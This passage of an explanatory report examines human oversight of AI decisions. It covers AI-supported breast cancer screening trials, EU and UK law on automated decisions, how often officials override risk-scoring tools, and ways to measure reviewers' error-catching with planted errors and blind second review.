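The most important check on such a design is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), reports a 12% lower rate with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI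 support was not more than 20% worse, and they did, but the evidence doesn't establish that AI "cuts" interval cancers, as a news headline said.

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that gain came from AI-supported readers finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have been found safely at the next screening, or might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 compared with 59), although the researchers present this only as a descriptive result.

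*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women that let the AI decide more. The AI cleared low-risk scans with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Every woman also had a standard double reading, so nobody's care depended on the AI alone and the researchers could compare the two methods on the same scans. In the UK, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues used past scans to simulate replacing the second of two readers with a Google system (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

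| Study | The AI's job | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Human reading | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Choose one or two readers and mark suspicious areas | 5.0 → 6.4 | 44% less | Most scans have only one reader |
| Spanish trial | Clear low-risk scans alone and support two readers on the rest | 6.3 → 7.3 | 64% less | 15% more women called back for tests |
| Kelly and colleagues (simulation) | Replace the second reader | 8.7 → 10.2 | 32% less time | 60% more readings to settle disagreements |

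The detection rates are not comparable between rows, because the programmes screen different women at different intervals. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging trials like these because they address different questions. It also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which an AI reading alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%.

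Another arrangement withholds the AI's results until people have finished reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided a woman was clear but the AI had flagged her scan, a panel of senior readers looked at it again with the AI's marks. This protects the first readings from anchoring and uses the AI to catch what people miss, but it saves no reading time because people still read every scan.

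England is now testing AI-supported screening on a much larger scale. A £10 million trial launched in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

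### When the cases change, or people want a human to decide

All these ways of dividing decisions between people and the AI depend on the AI's probabilities being right. In an earlier test, the OpenAI models that stated 98% confidence were right about 82% of the time. Under Agarwal and colleagues' rule, a company that believed the 98% figure would automate those answers even if people could get 88% of them right. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o's raw scores with the known answers to their statements. Few organisations have enough cases with known outcomes to do the same.

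Calibration can also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold using scans from 2016, then ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023. At the two screening services, it would have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Equipment may partly explain the high initial rates, since the system had also called back far more women in the older data on scans from a newer model of machine.

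A hospital will notice within weeks if it is recalling too many patients. Missed cancers are much harder to notice, especially if no radiologist reads the scans the AI clears. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in every 1,000 scans it clears, and then the rate doubles. If radiologists reread 1,000 of those scans, they would expect to find at most two missed cancers instead of one, which is too small a difference to reveal the change. Interval cancers would eventually reveal it, but they can take years to appear.

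A programme must also decide what to maximise. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, an AI that cleared everybody would be 99.4% accurate but find no cancers. Agarwal and colleagues' method can use a different goal, such as one that counts a missed cancer as far worse than a needless recall, but it can't determine how much worse. Suppose 10,000 low-risk scans contain two cancers, and radiologists who read them all would find one and call back 150 healthy women. Whether a human should read those scans is partly a value judgement about whether finding one cancer justifies 150 needless recalls.

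Some people will want a human to make every decision, whatever the figures show. At the time of Kelly and colleagues' study, the British screening programme required two human readers, and the law limits some fully automated decisions. If people must make every decision, the fact-checking results support showing them the AI's probability, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Three levels, like the colours of a traffic light, worked as well as exact percentages. With GPT-4o, having people decide every case led to 26 more errors per 1,000 statements than the best division of cases between people and the AI. The predicted difference with GPT-5.6 Sol is 37.

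## What does the law ask of human overseers, and do they override AI in practice?

European law already restricts decisions that machines make alone, and from December 2027 it will also set rules for how people oversee many AI systems. Neither set of rules specifies how many of an AI's errors an overseer must catch, so an overseer could follow the required procedure and still miss most of them.

### Article 14 and its delayed start

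The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

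A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation using a high-risk AI system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

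None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set new start dates, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed purposes, such as hiring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
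| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use on the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to comply with Article 14. The law firm briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, from White & Case, adds that negotiators were still discussing separate changes to EU data protection law.

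Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since teaching Skitka's students about it reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Article 14 also mentions over-reliance on advice but not the rejection of correct advice, which was the car buyers' main error.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments on the overseers, which cost more and depend on the setting.

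### When is a human decision really automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

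Because of the word "solely", a bank might have avoided the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

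In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that division. It held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract (ruling quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. The court sent the case back to Germany to settle whether a national exemption applied.

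The court did not say how strong the score's influence on the lender's decision must be. Agreement rates don't measure that influence, because they include decisions the lender would have made anyway. A lender could measure it by hiding the score on a random sample of applications and seeing how the decisions changed. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the advice and makes the decision, since SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies.

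Whether a person's involvement was "meaningful" is now an explicit criterion in British law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the new definition in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved.

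Most of the employers the ICO examined thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions. But the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also adopts four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. Software can meet the first condition, but the others depend heavily on how managers run the office.

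### How often officials overrule the machine

Public records and investigations give some idea of how often officials use their power to disagree.

| System | What it assesses | How often people departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | How much help an unemployed person should get | Fewer than 1 in 100 cases |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Risk that a prisoner will reoffend | 3.2% |
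| VioGén, Spanish police | Risk of further violence by a partner | About 5% |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Risk to a child after a report of neglect | About a third |
| Kentucky courts | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | At least two-thirds of recommendations for release without money bail |

The research group AlgorithmWatch reported the Polish figure, the newspaper La Vanguardia reported the RisCanvi figure, and a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported the VioGén figure. The Associated Press reported the Allegheny figure, also in 2022. In Kentucky, judges released 29% of defendants without money bail at the first decision. The economist Megan Stevenson calculated that they would have released about 90% if they had followed the recommendations.

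These numbers don't show how many errors people caught, but a low override rate does put a ceiling on that number:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / AI's error rate

The override rate is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of RisCanvi's accuracy. Staff changed 3.2% of its ratings, which could have corrected at most 16% of its errors if it were wrong about 20% of prisoners, but up to 80% if it were wrong about 4%.

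Three offices could each report that staff overrule the AI in 3 of every 100 cases. In the first, the AI makes 3 errors and staff correct them all. In the second, it makes 20 and staff notice only 3. In the third, it also makes 20, and staff notice 15 but feel free to change only 3. Training reviewers to spot errors might help the second office but would do little for the third, even though both report the same override rate.

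The Polish job centres had problems of both kinds. The software sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers could change the result. EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

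Performance targets can have the same effect as a prohibition. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to EDPS, their targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. Many employees processed notices without a proper review. Staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

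High override rates need equally careful interpretation. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for a Black defendant than for a White defendant with a similar risk score. An official who treated overrides as a sign of careful review would have counted these decisions as careful too.

The best field evidence that people can catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County. A software fault gave the child-welfare tool wrong information, so call screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they could not see the correct one. The screeners had evidence independent of the score, because they had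 heard the allegation and could look up the family's history. Similarly, the cardiologists who caught AMIE's mistakes did so by checking the patient's chart.

### Can a human check make a bad system more acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies can legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them.

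Green discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had objected that the company kept its method secret. The court required a written warning about the score's limitations. It allowed the score partly because judges were free to disagree with it, although nobody had shown that judges could tell which scores were wrong.

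Human oversight can also shift blame onto the staff who use a system. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to security footage. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives may well have deserved criticism, but blaming them draws attention away from the people who chose software that needed so much checking. Green warns that rules requiring human oversight make frontline staff answerable for failures that vendors and senior officials are better placed to prevent.

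Reviewers often have little chance to prevent errors. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A manager who allows two minutes per case and then disciplines a reviewer for missing an error protects the organisation by shifting the blame to the reviewer.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan. This would catch some problems that no individual reviewer can, such as a biased shortlist in which every choice looks reasonable. But it would be slow, and an agency could still present favourable laboratory results that don't hold up in a busy office.

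Green's first criticism is too sweeping if it means that people can't oversee algorithms at all. The Allegheny screeners had some success, as did Beck and colleagues' participants when an error was easy to check. But these differences in performance support the demand for evidence, since a policy that only requires "a human" covers both the screener with a family's records and the radiologist who accepts four wrong suggestions in five.

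### Reasons to keep a person that don't depend on accuracy

Some people defend human review for other reasons. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that certain decisions call for *individual justice*, judging people on their own circumstances and not only as members of a group with similar data. A parent who might lose custody of a child may reasonably want a person to listen to their explanation, even if a statistical model is more accurate on average.

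The legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Human officials can be hurried, prejudiced or unable to explain themselves, as the Kentucky results suggest. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may care more about getting the money than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

The case for a human reviewer is stronger on appeal than in routine review, because the claimant can supply information the system never had, such as a missing payslip, which an official can check. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 500 benefit claims, and routine reviewers correct 20% of these mistakes, leaving 400. If 30% of those 400 claimants appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct another 96. The remaining 304 people get nothing, and they are likely to include many who didn't understand the decision or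 were too ill to challenge it.

Accountability also depends on what the person can do. A named official who can see the evidence, change the outcome and explain it gives a claimant somebody to hold responsible. The Robodebt staff had the formal power to stop a notice, but their targets discouraged them from using it, so their involvement gave claimants little protection. A hearing with a person may be worthwhile even if it corrects no errors, but an organisation that offers one for the sake of dignity can't cite it as proof that the AI's errors are under control.

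### How to test the overseers

An organisation can measure its reviewers' performance directly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular "red team" exercises, in which testers insert anomalies and record how accurately and quickly staff respond. Airports have long used a similar test, adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of bags.

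Suppose a benefits office inserts 40 wrong recommendations among thousands of real ones over several months, and reviewers catch 26. The estimated catch rate is 26/40, or 65%. An approximate 95% range is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40)

which runs from about 50% to 80%. The office also needs to know how often reviewers overturn good advice, so it includes 400 recommendations that specialists have confirmed as correct. Reviewers overturn 12.

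| | Result | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50% to 80% |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 12 of 400 (3%) | 1.3% to 4.7% |

When an AI is right 95% of the time, human review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. These reviewers are nearly 22 times as likely, so in 1,000 cases they would correct 32.5 errors and introduce 28.5, a net gain of four correct decisions.

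But the test can't establish any gain. If the true catch rate were 50%, reviewers would correct only 25 errors and leave the office slightly worse off than the AI alone. Estimating the catch rate to within 5 points either way would take about 350 planted errors. Even a perfect result from a small test is weak reassurance, because reviewers who miss 10% of errors would still catch all 20 planted errors about one time in eight.

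The formula also treats every planted error as an independent trial. If four reviewers each saw ten errors and one reviewer missed nearly all of theirs, the overall rate would be a poor predictor of how a fifth reviewer would do.

Planted errors must resemble the system's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most altered digits but missed most breaches of the rules, so an office that planted only typing mistakes would overestimate how well its staff catch errors. The errors should also be rare, so that they don't put reviewers on their guard. Somebody must remove every planted recommendation before it affects a claimant. The EDPS advises running such exercises only when they won't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance.

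Qualifications can't replace such a test. When the Greek teachers reviewed deliberately wrong marks, those with postgraduate degrees and confidence in technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

*Blind second review* can find errors that nobody planted. A second person judges a sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's advice, and a specialist settles any disagreements. Suppose the first reviewer caught 30 real errors in the sample and the second caught 40, including 20 of the same ones. The first reviewer caught half of the errors the second found, which suggests that those 30 were about half of all the errors, or about 60 in total. Together they found 50, so they probably both missed about ten. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because people often miss the same errors.

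The EDPS gives 10% as an example of the share of logs to audit, and recommends including different types of outcome. This variety matters because people who wrongly lose a benefit may complain, but people who wrongly receive one rarely do.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Doing this for a random sample of one in 20 cases would be enough to show how often the advice changes their minds and in which direction. The EDPS also recommends testing staff periodically without the system, which could show whether their skills are fading.

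The checklist's suggested performance measures include error-detection rates and override frequency. Override frequency is a dangerous target because a reviewer told to overrule the AI in 5% of cases could simply reject one case in 20 at random. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that reviewer would overturn, on average, 19 correct decisions for every error corrected.

A better measure is whether overrides improve outcomes, but those outcomes are often unknown. If a judge detains someone the tool rated safe to release, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Comparing only the visible outcomes can make either the human decision-maker or the tool look better than they are.

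Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a partial solution, because judges with different habits then see similar defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this approach to study bail decisions in an American city. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.
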